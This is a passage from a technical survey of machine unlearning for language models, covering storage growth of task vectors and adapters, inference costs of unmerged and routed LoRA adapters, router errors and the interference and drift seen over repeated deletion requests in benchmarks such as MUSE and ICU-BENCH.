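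Stacking doesn't avoid these problems, because it gives the same output as merging. But stacking lets a developer withdraw a single adapter, which may justify the extra computation on each query during a trial period or while a request is under dispute. Once the removal is final, the developer has little reason to keep the adapter separate.

Routing protects retained ability best, provided the router works, because most questions go to the original model. It suits a hosted service where questions about the removed data are easy to recognise, such as those about one named author. It works poorly for scattered records, which share no name or topic that a router could detect. It also needs memory for all the adapters and adds a delay to each query. The developer must also choose how to handle questions the router can't classify confidently. LUMoE sends them to the original model, which keeps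 the service useful but may reveal the removed data. For medical records, it would be safer to apply the adapter to these questions and accept some unnecessary refusals.

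## What has to be stored, and how it grows

A developer who merges one edit into the model and expects no more requests needs no extra storage, since the edited weights replace the old ones. Storage grows when a method has to keep data for every request, which can take a couple of megabytes or as much as a full copy of the model each time, depending on the method.

### What each method has to keep

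With plain subtraction, the developer can delete the fine-tuned copy, the task vector and the old weights once the edited model passes its tests, and the next request starts from the edited model. Model State Arithmetic also needs the earlier checkpoint from which it computes its vectors, but one checkpoint can serve every request to remove data used in training after that checkpoint. Training in shards takes far more space. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, the developer saves up to 1,000 model states before any deletion request arrives, which takes up to 14 TB for a 14 GB model.

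Other methods rebuild the edited model from the original for each removal request. *CATA* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes each vector by fine-tuning the original model, keeps only the largest 30% of the vector's entries, and combines it with all the earlier vectors. The developer therefore has to store the original weights and one sparse vector per request. MCU, the merging method in *A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning*, does the same with adapters.

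A routed system needs the original weights, every adapter, and whatever the router uses to recognise a question. LUMoE's lists of names take almost no space, and O3's detectors can be small if they share a base model. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) describes a router with a shared base of 150 million parameters, which takes 300 MB at 16 bits. Each rank-32 adapter adds 49,152 numbers per adapted matrix, so a detector with a hundred adapted matrices would add about 10 MB, also at 16 bits.

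With SIFT-Masks, the developer stores the base model, the summed vector, and masks for only the people whose data is still in the model, so storage shrinks with each deletion.

### The size of each item

A model with $N$ weights of $b$ bits each takes up $M = Nb/8$ bytes. A dense task vector has one entry per weight, so it also takes up $M$ bytes. A mask stores one bit per weight and takes up $M/b$ bytes. For a 16-bit model, that is 1/16 of a model copy rather than the earlier figure of 1/32, so 500 masks take up as much space as about 31 copies instead of 16.

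An adapter's size depends on its rank $r$ and on the dimensions of the matrices it changes:

$$\text{adapter size} = \frac{b}{8}\sum_{\text{matrices}} r\,(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$$

Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, each with four 4,096 by 4,096 attention matrices. A rank-16 adapter on all of them has $32 \times 4 \times 16 \times 8{,}192$, or 16.8 million, parameters and takes 33.6 MB at 16 bits per parameter. Adapting the three larger matrices in each layer as well increases the size to 80 MB.

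For a sparse vector, the developer has to record where the remaining entries belong as well as their values. The simplest way is a one-bit map of all the weights, so a vector that keeps a fraction $p$ of its entries takes

$$M\left(p + \frac{1}{b}\right)$$

Storing 30% of a vector's entries at 16 bits each, plus a map with one bit per entry to mark their positions, takes 36% as much space as the 16-bit model. Listing each position as a 32-bit number would raise this to 90% and cancel most of the storage saving. A list takes less space than a map only when the vector keeps fewer than about 3% of its entries. At the 30% used by Lin and colleagues, three vectors take more space than the model, although the paper describes the storage overhead of its sparse vectors as very low.

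The table applies these formulas to a model with 7 billion weights stored at 16 bits each, or 14 GB in total. It leaves out the one copy of the model that every method needs.

| Kept for each request | Size | Each | 100 requests | 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the edited model replaces the old one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dense task vector, or a full checkpoint | $M$ | 14 GB | 1.4 TB | 140 TB |
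| Largest 30% of a task vector, with positions | $M(0.3 + 1/16)$ | 5.1 GB | 508 GB | 51 TB |
| Task vector at 4 bits per entry | $M/4$ | 3.5 GB | 350 GB | 35 TB |
| Task vector compressed to an eighth | $M/8$ | 1.75 GB | 175 GB | 17.5 TB |
| One-bit mask (per person still in the model) | $M/16$ | 875 MB | 87.5 GB | 8.75 TB |
| Rank-16 adapter on the attention matrices | see formula | 33.6 MB | 3.4 GB | 336 GB |
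| The same adapter at one bit per parameter | 1/16 of the above | 2.1 MB | 210 MB | 21 GB |

In every row but the first, storage grows in proportion to the number of requests, and the size of each item determines how fast. At 100 requests, even dense vectors fit on a single large drive. At 10,000, they need many drives, while the adapters still fit on a laptop.

A mask takes 26 times as much space as the adapter, because it covers every weight in the model. Kuo and colleagues avoid this by masking adapters. Separate adapters for their 2,500 Reddit users took 95 GB. Replacing them with one summed adapter and 2,500 masks reduced this to 3.01 GB and lowered accuracy from 86% to 82%. Without the masks, the summed adapter took only 38 MB, but its accuracy was 59%.

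### A measured adapter bank

The storage figures for MCU come from Qwen2-VL-7B, a model for images and text. Each request adds a 92.2 MiB adapter to the bank, which takes 1.80 GiB after 20 requests, 4.50 GiB after 50 and 9.00 GiB after 100. The bank would reach the size of the full model, 15.46 GiB, at about the 172nd request.

The MCU paper calculates that storing a request as an adapter takes about 172 times less space than a full checkpoint. It notes that this comparison applies only if the developer has to keep past states of the model. If only the latest state matters, a developer who edits the model repeatedly still has only one full model to store.

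Even when past states matter, the saving is less than 172-fold, because the adapters are useless without the original model, which must also be stored. A hundred full checkpoints take 1,546 GiB, whereas a hundred adapters and the original take 24.5 GiB, a 63-fold saving. This saving comes from using adapters and doesn't depend on merging them. A developer who trains each removal as a LoRA adapter on top of the previous ones can also archive those adapters, and rebuild any past state by adding to the original every adapter up to that point.

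If the developer doesn't need to keep past states of the model, MCU takes more space than repeated editing. MCU merges all the adapters again at each new request, so the developer has to store the original model, the adapter bank and the merged model that users query. After 100 requests, these take about 40 GiB, compared with 15.46 GiB for a model that the developer overwrites at each request.

### Disk space and GPU memory

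The totals so far are for disk space, which is cheap. GPU memory is much scarcer, and every GPU that runs a copy of the model needs its own copy of whatever the model uses.

Merging keeps GPU memory constant because the GPU holds one ordinary model, however many adapters are stored on disk. MCU merges on the CPU, where combining 100 adapters and saving the result took about four minutes. Stacking requires every adapter to be in GPU memory, and 10,000 adapters of the size in the table would fill more than four 80 GB GPUs, not counting the model.

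With routing, only the adapters in use need to be in GPU memory. *LoRASpace* (2026), a system for image-generation adapters, keeps them in CPU memory and streams them to the GPU when needed. Keeping them all on the GPU avoids the transfer but limits their number. Park and Lee (2026) calculate in *BQ-LoRA* that an 80 GB GPU can hold about 2,500 ordinary adapters, or 39,000 if each parameter takes one bit. A bank of 10,000 would fit on that GPU only in the one-bit form.

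Whole task vectors take much more memory to keep ready. *D-QRELO* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured GPU memory for several fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Four versions stored as separate models took 63.1 GB, and eight did not fit in 80 GB. With one shared base model and each version's weight difference compressed to an eighth of its size, sixteen versions took 62.9 GB. Each extra version still added about 3 GB, so an 80 GB GPU could hold only around twenty.

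### Why anyone keeps the bank after merging

The most immediate reason to store each adapter separately is to handle the next removal request. MCU compares the adapters with one another before adding them up, so it needs each one, whereas plain addition needs only their sum.

CATA keeps every sparse vector, but its arithmetic needs only four running totals per weight: the sum and number of the positive changes, and the sum and number of the negative ones. For each weight, the method adds up all the changes to find the dominant sign, then averages the changes that have that sign. Suppose three requests change a weight by 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2. The positive changes sum to 0.5 and the negative ones to −0.1, so the dominant sign is positive and the result is 0.5/2, or 0.25. If a fourth request changes the weight by −0.6, the negative changes sum to −0.7, so the dominant sign becomes negative and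 the result is −0.7/2, or −0.35.

With 32-bit sums and 16-bit counts, these totals take 12 bytes per weight, or 84 GB for the 7-billion-weight model. That is a lot for one request, but the totals don't grow with further requests, and from the seventeenth request onwards they are smaller than the vectors.

However, running totals don't record which change came from which request. A developer may need that record in an audit, to show which edit answered a particular person's request. The record is also necessary to roll back a removal that turns out to be mistaken or does unexpected damage. The developer could keep recent adapters separate and combine the older ones into a single adapter once the time for disputes has passed. MCU mentions combining adapters in stages to save space, with the drawback that this can lose the structure of individual requests.

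Keeping the forget set and retraining the adapter whenever it was needed would take even less space, since a million tokens of English text is about 4 MB, but the developer would not have deleted the data. Keeping the adapter instead avoids this problem, although a stored adapter or vector may also reveal something about what it removed.

Once the developer retrains the model without any of the forget sets, or replaces it with a new one trained without them, the old adapters are useful only as records. The storage needed therefore depends on how many requests arrive between two such retrainings, which may be far below 10,000.

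### How far vectors and adapters compress

Task vectors compress better than the weights themselves. Storing a number in fewer bits means rounding it to one of a limited set of evenly spaced values, and with $b$ bits the largest rounding error is

$$\frac{\text{largest value} - \text{smallest value}}{2\,(2^b - 1)}$$

The entries of a task vector typically span a range about ten times narrower than the weights, so rounding them to the same number of bits produces errors about ten times smaller. Kim, Lee and colleagues tested this on eight fine-tuned versions of a CLIP model in *Task Vector Quantization for Memory-Efficient Model Merging* (2025). At 4 bits, rounding the fine-tuned weights cut average accuracy from 90.5% to 4.2%, while rounding the task vectors left it at 90.5%. Rounding the task vectors to 3 bits worked equally well, but at 2 bits accuracy fell to 83.5%.

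For a larger CLIP model, 4-bit rounding reduced the storage for 20 vectors from 22.8 GB to 2.9 GB. Storing their shared part once, with a 2-bit correction for each vector, reduced the total to 1.7 GB. This second method looks less suitable for unlearning. In the eight-task test, it raised the models' average accuracy on the seven tasks each had not been fine-tuned for from 38.7% to 58.2%, probably because the shared part included changes from those tasks. A similar mixture in a bank of removals would make it harder to withdraw one request without affecting the rest.

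These experiments added abilities to a model rather than removing them. A developer who subtracts a task vector multiplies its rounding errors by the strength $s$, along with the rest of the vector. This hardly matters at a strength near 1, but it could matter a great deal at 64, the strength Unmerge needed on a language model.

Compression also gets harder as fine-tuning changes the weights more. Li, Song and colleagues found that the average change in a weight was four times as large after training on 14 million examples as after 100,000. On five heavily fine-tuned models, an older method that stores only the sign of each change and a shared magnitude lost 56% of performance. The researchers added a low-rank correction for the remaining error, which doubled the storage to an eighth of the full difference and cut the loss to 6%. Most forget sets are small, so the task vectors trained on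 them should be among the easier ones to compress.

Adapters, though already small, can be compressed. In a test on mathematics and code, *Enhancing Delta Compression in LLMs via SVD-based Quantization Error Minimization* (2025) compressed an existing LoRA adapter fourfold with a loss of 0.3 points. Park and Lee achieved greater compression by training adapters in which every parameter is +1 or −1, with a learned scale for each layer. This reduced the size of a rank-16 adapter for Qwen2.5-7B from 19,712 KB to 1,303 KB and raised its average benchmark score from 63.7 to 66.5. On Llama-2 models, the scores were within 0.9 points of those of ordinary adapters. The developer has to train the adapter this way from the start, so the method can't compress a bank of existing adapters.

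Nobody has shown that one-bit adapters are good at removal, and there is some reason to doubt it. Park and Lee found that their one-bit adapters spread the change almost evenly over all 16 available directions, while ordinary ones concentrated it in about half of them. That seems harmless or even useful for learning a new task, but a removal edit that acts in more directions may also disturb more of the retained inputs.

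The largest reduction comes from describing all the adapters with one shared set of directions, so that each needs only a few coefficients of its own. *Shared LoRA Subspaces for almost Strict Continual Learning* (Kaushik, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) cut the storage for six adapters from 81.6 MB to 0.29 MB, a 281-fold reduction. The average score fell from 83.4 to 78.7, mostly because one task dropped from 86.8 to 68.4. In an adapter bank, a loss like this could mean that one person's removal fails while the average still looks acceptable. Kaushik and colleagues recovered the full score by fine-tuning again on data from the earlier tasks, but in unlearning that data would be the forget sets, which the developer was supposed to delete.

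Whatever the format, the safest order is to compress the edit first, then test and merge the compressed version. If the developer merges the full-precision edit but stores only a compressed copy, subtracting that copy later leaves the compression error in the weights. The developer then loses the exact subtraction that separate training makes possible.

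## What the edit costs at inference

A merged edit adds no computation per query, because the edited matrix is the same size as the original. An unmerged adapter adds computation to every query that passes through it. If the system also has to choose between adapters, that can take more computation than running the adapter.

### When merging doesn't work

*A Note on LoRA* (2024) reports that merging in production is worthwhile mainly when response time is critical and the same model runs on many GPUs. A removal that applies to every user of a popular model fits that description. In other cases, merging may be impossible or awkward.

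A routed system can't merge in advance, because the right adapter depends on the query. It could merge the chosen adapter at each query, but computing $BA$ for a $d \times d$ matrix takes $rd^2$ multiplications, as many as passing $r$ tokens through $W$. Merging a rank-128 adapter takes as much arithmetic as processing a 128-token prompt. *Forecasting LLM Inference Performance via Hardware-Agnostic Analytical Modeling* (2025) puts this at 1.67 trillion operations for Llama-2-7B, and calculates that merging at every query would increase the time to first token by more than 50% on short prompts.

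A merged model also handles only one adapter at a time, so queries that need a different one have to wait. *Empower Vision Applications with LoRA LMM* (2024) describes a way round this. The server merges one adapter, and cancels it for queries that need another:

$$h = (W + B_1A_1)x - B_1A_1x + B_2A_2x$$

Merging an adapter into the base model is worthwhile when that adapter gets much of the traffic. With routed removals, most queries need no adapter, so leaving the base model unmerged is simpler.

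Merging can also fail if the base model is quantised, with each weight rounded to a coarse grid of 8-bit or 4-bit values. Tran and Yu (2026), in *EpiLoRA*, point out that merging into such a model changes only the weights whose update exceeds half a grid step. If the step is 0.1, adding 0.04 to a stored weight of 0.3 gives 0.34, which rounds back to 0.3. A removal made up of many small changes could disappear this way.

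Merging the update into the original 16-bit weights and quantising afterwards is safer. Those weights lie at arbitrary points between grid values, so with a grid step of 0.1, an update of 0.04 pushes about 40% of them across a rounding boundary, and each of these moves by a full step. The average change is then about 0.04, as intended, although no individual weight changes by that amount. The developer still has to test the removal again on the quantised model.

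A hosting company may keep one base model on its GPUs and run each customer's adapter beside it. Merging one customer's adapter into the base would create a separate model, so the company could no longer process that customer's queries together with everyone else's. This affects only removals that apply to some of the customers, for example because one has lost its licence to certain documents. The company can merge a removal that applies to everyone into the shared base, but should then check that the customers' own adapters still work.

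### The arithmetic of an unmerged adapter

For each token, the original matrix takes $d_{\text{in}}d_{\text{out}}$ multiplications. The adapter first multiplies by $A$ and then by $B$, which takes $r(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$. The relative increase is

$$\frac{r(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})}{d_{\text{in}}d_{\text{out}}}$$

For a square matrix $W$ that is 4,096 wide, an adapter of rank 16 adds 131,072 multiplications per token to the matrix's 16,777,216, or 0.78%. A hundred stacked adapters add 78%, and 128 take as many multiplications as $W$. Beyond 128, a developer who wants to keep the base weights untouched would do better to add all the adapters into one full-size matrix and run that beside $W$.

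The increase for the whole model is smaller if only some matrices have adapters. A rank-16 adapter on the attention matrices of Llama-2-7B adds about 0.25%, so a hundred add 25%. Gao and colleagues measured a similar increase for the single adapter in O3, which raised the arithmetic per token from 13,215 million operations to 13,255 million, or 0.3%.

### Why the measured delay is larger

Counting multiplications greatly underestimates the delay an adapter adds. A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and for each token the GPU has to read all the weights from memory. When the GPU processes few queries at once, this reading takes longer than the multiplying. An adapter has few weights to read, but it adds small operations that have to run one after another, and each takes a minimum amount of time however little it computes.

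Tran and Yu found that the adapter's operations took about 13 microseconds per matrix on an H100 GPU, although reading $A$ and $B$ takes only about one microsecond. The table gives their times for one layer of Qwen3-8B, an open language model, as it generates a single token in vLLM, a widely used serving engine, and in EpiLoRA, their extension to vLLM. The percentages give the adapter's time relative to the time for the base multiplications in the same system.

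| GPU | Base multiplications, vLLM | Adapter, vLLM | Adapter, EpiLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| L40S | 413 µs | 97 µs (23%) | 46 µs (11%) |
| H100 | 126 µs | 53 µs (42%) | 12 µs (10%) |
| H200 | 104 µs | 57 µs (55%) | 10 µs (10%) |
| Blackwell | 286 µs | 54 µs (19%) | 17 µs (6%) |

EpiLoRA saves most of this time by starting the multiplication by $A$ first and running the base multiplication alongside it. It then adds the adapter's contribution as the GPU writes out the result, so the output goes to memory only once. For models with 8 or 9 billion weights, this cut the time per token by 12 to 24% on H100 and H200 GPUs compared with vLLM's fastest configuration.

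Quantising the base model increases the adapter's relative overhead, because the base multiplications speed up and the adapter's operations don't. With vLLM's default settings on part of a Blackwell GPU, one rank-64 adapter added 16% to the response time of a 16-bit model, 26% at 8 bits and 43% at 4 bits. The formula gives only about 3% for rank 64 at this model's width. A developer who quantises a model to save money therefore loses some of the saving by leaving the unlearning adapter unmerged.

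*LoRAFusion* (2025) reports a similar effect in training, where the base multiplications took only 59% of the forward pass time. The adapter's operations were slow mainly because the GPU had to read the layer's large input again for very little arithmetic. Changing the rank from 16 to 32 hardly affected speed, so a lower rank saves storage but probably little time.

Another option is to fuse the adapter into the base multiplication. In a one-layer test, *zFLoRA* (2025) found almost no delay with a fully fused adapter, but a significant delay when only $W$ and $A$ were joined into one matrix.

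### Serving many adapters at once

A serving engine usually processes many users' queries as a batch, so that it reads each base matrix once for all of them. Queries with different adapters can share the multiplication by $W$, but their adapter computations can't be part of it, as *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) explains. Tran and Yu credit two earlier systems, Punica and S-LoRA, with making such mixed batches practical. vLLM's adapter code derives from Punica.

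Mixed batches still slow down as the number of different adapters grows. In *LoRazor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran batches of 256 queries through vLLM. Going from 8 adapters to 128 raised the median time per token from 21.9 to 48.8 milliseconds for Llama-3.2-3B, and from 35.7 to 80.0 for Mistral-7B. This happened because vLLM reserved, for each adapter, enough GPU work for the whole batch. An adapter used by ten queries needed one block of 16 rows but got 16 blocks.

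Matching the reserved work to the largest group of queries sharing an adapter cut the adapters' own running time by 28% at 128 adapters, without changing the answers. LoRazor also switches adapters off partway through an answer. With both changes, it handled up to three times as many queries as vLLM, with an average relative loss of accuracy of 2.9%. Switching adapters off early looks unsafe for removals, because an adapter might start a refusal and the original model could then supply the deleted fact.

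Better software helps less when the engine has to keep the adapters on throughout. With 32 customers' adapters, EpiLoRA processed 5 to 9% more than vLLM on seven of nine combinations of GPU and model.

Large services spread their adapters over many servers. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) describes LoRAServe, which places adapters on servers and moves them as traffic changes. Compared with earlier systems on traffic from production services, it achieved up to twice the throughput, cut the wait for the first token by up to a factor of nine, and met the same speed targets with up to 50% fewer GPUs. Much of the problem it solves comes from serving adapters of different ranks together. A developer who trains every removal adapter can avoid this by using the same rank for all of them.

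These measurements are for services where nearly every query uses an adapter. A routed bank of removals should add less overhead, because few queries need one. If 1% of questions concern removed data, a batch of 256 contains two or three that need an adapter, even if the bank holds thousands. Stacking takes more computation because every query runs every adapter.

An adapter that isn't already in GPU memory has to be loaded first. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) reports that loading took an image-generation service 4.4 seconds on average over 27,415 loads, and more than 8 seconds in the slowest 1%. Requests with one adapter ran for 39.2 seconds, compared with 23.6 seconds without one. Loading explains only part of that gap, because the requests may have differed in other ways and the service can load an adapter during other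 work. Text adapters can load much faster. If the 33.6 MB adapter from the storage example is already in CPU memory, copying it to the GPU over a 25 GB/s link takes little more than a millisecond.

Switching adapters mid-conversation causes a different delay. A language model keeps a cache of intermediate results for the text it has already read, so it doesn't have to process that text again for each new token. *Activated LoRA* (2025) explains that an ordinary adapter can't reuse the base model's cache, because the adapter would have produced different results. If a user asks about a removed person late in a long conversation, the system has to process the whole conversation again with the adapter on. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) warns that such delays can build up into queues that slow everyone's queries.

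Activated LoRA avoids recomputing cached results when the model switches to an adapter, because it changes the weights only for tokens after the switch. It matched the accuracy of ordinary adapters on a set of fine-tuning tasks, but unlearning is a harder test because results cached for a person's name before the switch would come from the unedited model and might already encode facts about that person.

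### What it costs to choose an adapter

O3's detectors share one frozen language model, RoBERTa-large, but each detector's adapter changes the model's intermediate outputs. The system therefore has to run every question through RoBERTa-large once for each past unlearning request.

Gao and colleagues report that O3 adds 5.6% to the computation at inference. They counted operations and gave no running time. In their count, detection takes 709 million operations, which is what a model the size of RoBERTa-large, with about 355 million weights, needs to process one token. The 5.6% therefore seems to cover only one detector. With $T$ past requests, the detectors add about $5.4\% \times T$ to the work of reading the question. They don't process the answer, so the relative increase is smaller when answers are long.

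| Past requests | Extra work while reading the question | Extra work overall, if the answer is as long as the question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 16% | 8% |
| 10 | 54% | 27% |
| 100 | 537% | 268% |

The delay needn't grow as fast as the computation, because the passes are independent and can run in parallel. They form a mixed batch of the kind vLLM handles, with the same question repeated for each adapter. The relative increase in computation is also smaller for larger models. For a model with 70 billion weights, a hundred detectors would add about 50% to the work of reading the question. Gao and colleagues suggest replacing the separate detector with the main model's internal representations, which they estimate would cut the extra computation by about 95%.

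LUMoE takes longer for each question but makes the same number of checks however many adapters it has. It prompts its commercial router twice, first to choose which of nine classes the input belongs to, such as films or people, and then to choose which name from a list for that class matches the input. Li and colleagues measured about two seconds for this matching and about four more for merging an adapter. If 1% of questions concern removed subjects, the average delay is 2.04 seconds, nearly all of it from questions that don't need an adapter.

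The four seconds are probably avoidable. By the earlier calculation, merging a rank-35 adapter takes as much arithmetic as processing a 35-token prompt, which a modern GPU can do in milliseconds. LUMoE merges each adapter into a copy of the base model and caches the result, so it doesn't have to merge again for the next question on the same subject. But a cached copy of a 7-billion-weight model takes about 14 GB at 16 bits, compared with 170 MB for the adapter. Running the adapters unmerged would avoid the merging and the copies.

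The lists of names are harder to scale. They are short in the LUMoE experiments, but if one class contained 10,000 people, at three tokens per name, the second prompt would be about 30,000 tokens long for every question about a person. The developer would also send another company the names of people who had asked for erasure, along with every user's question.

A local router keeps that information in-house. The smaller of the two open routers tested with LUMoE has 4 billion weights and the main model has 7 billion, so reading the question twice with the router takes more arithmetic than reading it once with the main model. Using a local router makes sense only if the main model is much larger.

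Retrieval by similarity takes far less computation. AdapterSwap uses a small language model to convert the question into a list of 768 numbers, compresses the list, and compares the result with a statistical summary of each adapter's data. The small model runs once, however many adapters there are. Fleshman and colleagues found that the share of correct choices fell from the 69–81% given earlier to 45–53% when the compression method ignored the adapters' labels.

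*LoRAWeaver* (2026) describes a way to select adapters without a trained router. It stores one typical output direction for each adapter, then picks the adapters whose response to the question is most closely aligned with their stored direction. A developer can add an adapter to the bank without retraining anything. But the stored direction is computed from examples of the adapter's data and may preserve information about them, which is a drawback if those examples are the forget set.

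AC-LoRA, a 2025 system designed for controlling which users can access which data, also retrieves adapters for each question. *Orthogonal Subspace Projection for Continual Machine Unlearning via SVD-Based LoRA* groups it with systems that compute a weight for each adapter and add up the weighted results:

$$h = Wx + \sum_{k=1}^{N} \alpha_k(x)\, B_kA_kx$$

As written, the formula runs all $N$ adapters, so a hundred rank-16 adapters would again add 78% at width 4,096, on top of the router. Skipping adapters with negligible weights would avoid most of that. The paper doesn't report a measured routing time. Because the formula's weights always add up to 1, the model would still apply some combination of removal adapters to an unrelated question, unless the developer includes an adapter that changes nothing.

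### What happens when the router is wrong

Suppose the original model answers 90% of questions about removed data correctly, and the model with the right adapter 10%. If the router misses a share $m$ of these questions and so leaves them to the original model, overall accuracy on the removed data is

$$0.1(1-m) + 0.9m$$

This gives 12.4% if the router misses 3% and 30% if it misses 25%, roughly AdapterSwap's error rate. When AdapterSwap picks the wrong adapter, the answer gets worse but the deleted pages don't come back, because its adapters add knowledge instead of suppressing it. Combining several adapters doesn't fix the worse answers. The right adapter was among the top three at least 93% of the time, but using all three raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity from 2.4 to 25.8.

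When a model uses suppression adapters, changing the router can weaken the forgetting. When Li and colleagues replaced LUMoE's router with GPT-4o, the forgetting score fell from 0.99 to 0.81 on one request and from 0.96 to 0.86 on another. With Gemini as the router, all four scores stayed at 0.93 or above. Rewording the questions usually made little difference, though one set of rewordings lowered the score on one request to 0.80.

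*Orthogonal Subspace Projection for Continual Machine Unlearning via SVD-Based LoRA* reports an even worse result for a routed system. After 30 requests to remove classes of images from a small classifier, the system had preserved the retained classes by removing almost nothing. It still recognised 59.1% of the images it was meant to remove, close to the original model's overall accuracy of 60.4%.

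In O3, forgetting can depend heavily on how the router treats uncertain cases. Accuracy on a forget set of science questions was 38.0% with a strict switch that turned the adapter fully on or off, and 9.3% with O3's graded weights. Retained accuracy was almost the same. The difference may be partly because the published formula gives every question at least half of the adapter's effect. On requests sorted by topic, the strict switch did nearly as well as the graded weights.

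Questions about removed data are hardest to distinguish from questions about similar data that was retained. Gao and colleagues measured how often O3's detector ranks a random question about removed data above a random question about something else. It did so at least 99.4% of the time for the science questions, and between 92.5% and 97.8% of the time when comparing TOFU's removed authors with its retained ones. Deletion requests from a company's customers are probably more like the TOFU case.

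A user can also reword a question many times. If a router misses 3% of questions and each rewording is an independent attempt, 50 rewordings give the user a 78% chance of getting past the router at least once. Real misses aren't independent, so the true figure may be higher or lower. Ordinary conversation can cause misses too. After a question about a removed person, the user may ask "Where was she born?", which contains no name, so the router also has to process the earlier messages.

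The opposite error is attaching an adapter to an unrelated question, which may cause a needless refusal. This was rare in LUMoE, whose scores on four general tests fell by at most half a point. It is likely to be more common in systems with a separate detector for each request, because the errors add up. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of unrelated questions, and the errors are independent, ten detectors together flag about 10% of them and a hundred flag about 63%. To keep the total at 5% with a hundred detectors, each may wrongly flag only about one unrelated question in 2,000. Making a detector that strict causes it to miss more of the questions it should catch.

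## Handling one deletion after another

A single removal may do little harm, but the harm can build up as deletion requests keep arriving for a deployed model. In *sequential unlearning*, the developer applies each removal to the model left by the previous removal. Alternatively, the developer can make every task vector or adapter from the original model and recombine them all whenever a request arrives. With either approach, the model can lose abilities it was meant to keep and recover deleted knowledge. Exact subtraction avoids both problems, but only if the developer trained the model in separate parts.

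### How one removal disturbs another

*Interference* occurs when several edits change the same directions in the weights and so undo some of the forgetting or damage abilities the model should keep. Suppose that removing Ann's records lowers a weight by 0.3 and removing Ben's raises it by 0.2. The weight ends up only 0.1 below its original value, so Ben's removal has undone two thirds of the change made to that weight for Ann's. If this happens to enough weights, the model can answer questions about Ann again, which is called *re-emergence*.

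Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* that training on the retain set to repair retained abilities during a later deletion request may also bring back knowledge that an earlier request removed.

Edits that agree with each other cause a different problem. If a developer subtracts several task vectors $\tau_i$ at strength $s$, the average squared change in a layer's output on retained inputs is

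$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim R}\Big\|s\sum_i \tau_i x\Big\|^2 = s^2 \sum_i \sum_j \mathrm{tr}(\tau_i\, \Sigma_R\, \tau_j^\top)$$

where $\Sigma_R$ is again the average of $xx^\top$ over the retain set. The terms with $i = j$ give the damage that each edit does alone. The other terms are close to zero if the edits push the outputs in unrelated directions, and large if they push the same way. A hundred equal edits therefore change retained outputs about 10 times as much as one edit if they are unrelated, and 100 times as much if they are aligned. Removal edits probably do have something in common, since each one makes the model worse at answering a similar kind of question. The resulting gradual loss of retained ability is known as *drift*.

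### Sequential unlearning over 4 and 100 requests

*MUSE* (2024) includes an early test of repeated deletion. It divides 3.3 million tokens of news articles into four forget sets and removes them one after another. With gradient ascent, NPO and versions of both that add a retain term, the model's usefulness tended to fall significantly with each request. Usefulness was also lower after removing a larger single forget set, so some of the loss comes from the amount of data removed.

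*A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) repeated this test with a larger set of pre-training text as retained data, and both NPO and the paper's own method preserved usefulness well through all four requests. Drift therefore depends partly on how much retained data the developer can train on. *FIT* (2026) still found a rapid decline after a few requests, although a single removal had minimal impact.

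*ICU-BENCH* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) extended the sequence to 100 requests. The benchmark contains 1,000 invented people, half with a medical report and half with an employment contract. The researchers fine-tuned models that handle images and text on these documents, then removed seven people's data at each request. After every ten requests, they also tested the models on 180 people whose data should stay. Most of the questions are multiple-choice. Some show the document with the answer hidden so that the model can't read it from the page.

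The table shows results for Qwen2-VL-7B under GA-Diff, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. The last column comes from a separate test of general questions about images.

| Requests | Latest forget sets, document questions | Retain set, document questions | Latest forget sets, text questions | Retain set, text questions | General image questions |
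|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.2% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 91.7% | 65.8% |
| 10 | 69.3% | 71.6% | 78.1% | 86.9% | 54.5% |
| 20 | 21.8% | 60.0% | 52.8% | 84.1% | 53.7% |
| 50 | 15.2% | 47.8% | 45.8% | 46.3% | 41.1% |
| 100 | 25.3% | 45.5% | 66.7% | 67.5% | 44.7% |

The original model scored about 90% on the document questions, about 95% on the text questions and 76.8% on the general ones.

The first request removed almost nothing. Accuracy on those seven people's documents fell from 91.2% to 88.2%, or about one question. With the same training settings, accuracy on the latest forget sets was down to 21.8% by the twentieth request. Most of that apparent forgetting probably comes from damage accumulated over the earlier requests. After 100 requests, the model did equally badly on text questions about the people it should have forgotten and those it should have remembered.

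Other methods failed sooner. Gradient ascent without a retain term made both models tested unusable. NPO, whose loss also has no retain term as Wang and colleagues write it, gave no usable results from the tenth request onwards. Belieni and colleagues found that NPO with a retain term lowered a usefulness score from 0.599 to 0.496 over only five requests. So the weakening updates that make NPO safer than gradient ascent for one removal aren't enough for repeated removals.

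MANU, a method that switches off selected neurons, ended with 21.8% accuracy on the latest forget sets and 25.2% on the retain set, about what guessing among four options would give. A developer who looked only at the forget-set accuracy might think the removals had worked.

Wang and colleagues measure re-emergence by testing the model on all earlier forget sets after every ten requests. They average the rises in accuracy, counting falls as zero. Over 100 requests, MMUnlearner, a method designed for models of this kind, had an average rebound of 5.45 points, or 49 points in total across the nine intervals. The average was only 0.28 points for GA-Diff and 0.34 for MANU, but a low figure isn't always a good sign, because a model that has stopped working can't regain knowledge.

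The measure can also show a rebound even when no knowledge has returned, because the collection of earlier forget sets keeps growing. Suppose accuracy is 20% on the first ten requests and 40% on the next ten. Adding the second group to the collection raises the average to 30%, which counts as a ten-point rebound. Wang and colleagues also plot each group separately, and a developer should do the same.

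### Merging adapters made from the original model

MCU, the merging method from *A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning*, trains each adapter on the original model with GA-Diff, so no adapter depends on earlier requests. When a new request arrives, MCU merges all the adapters, separately for each weight matrix.

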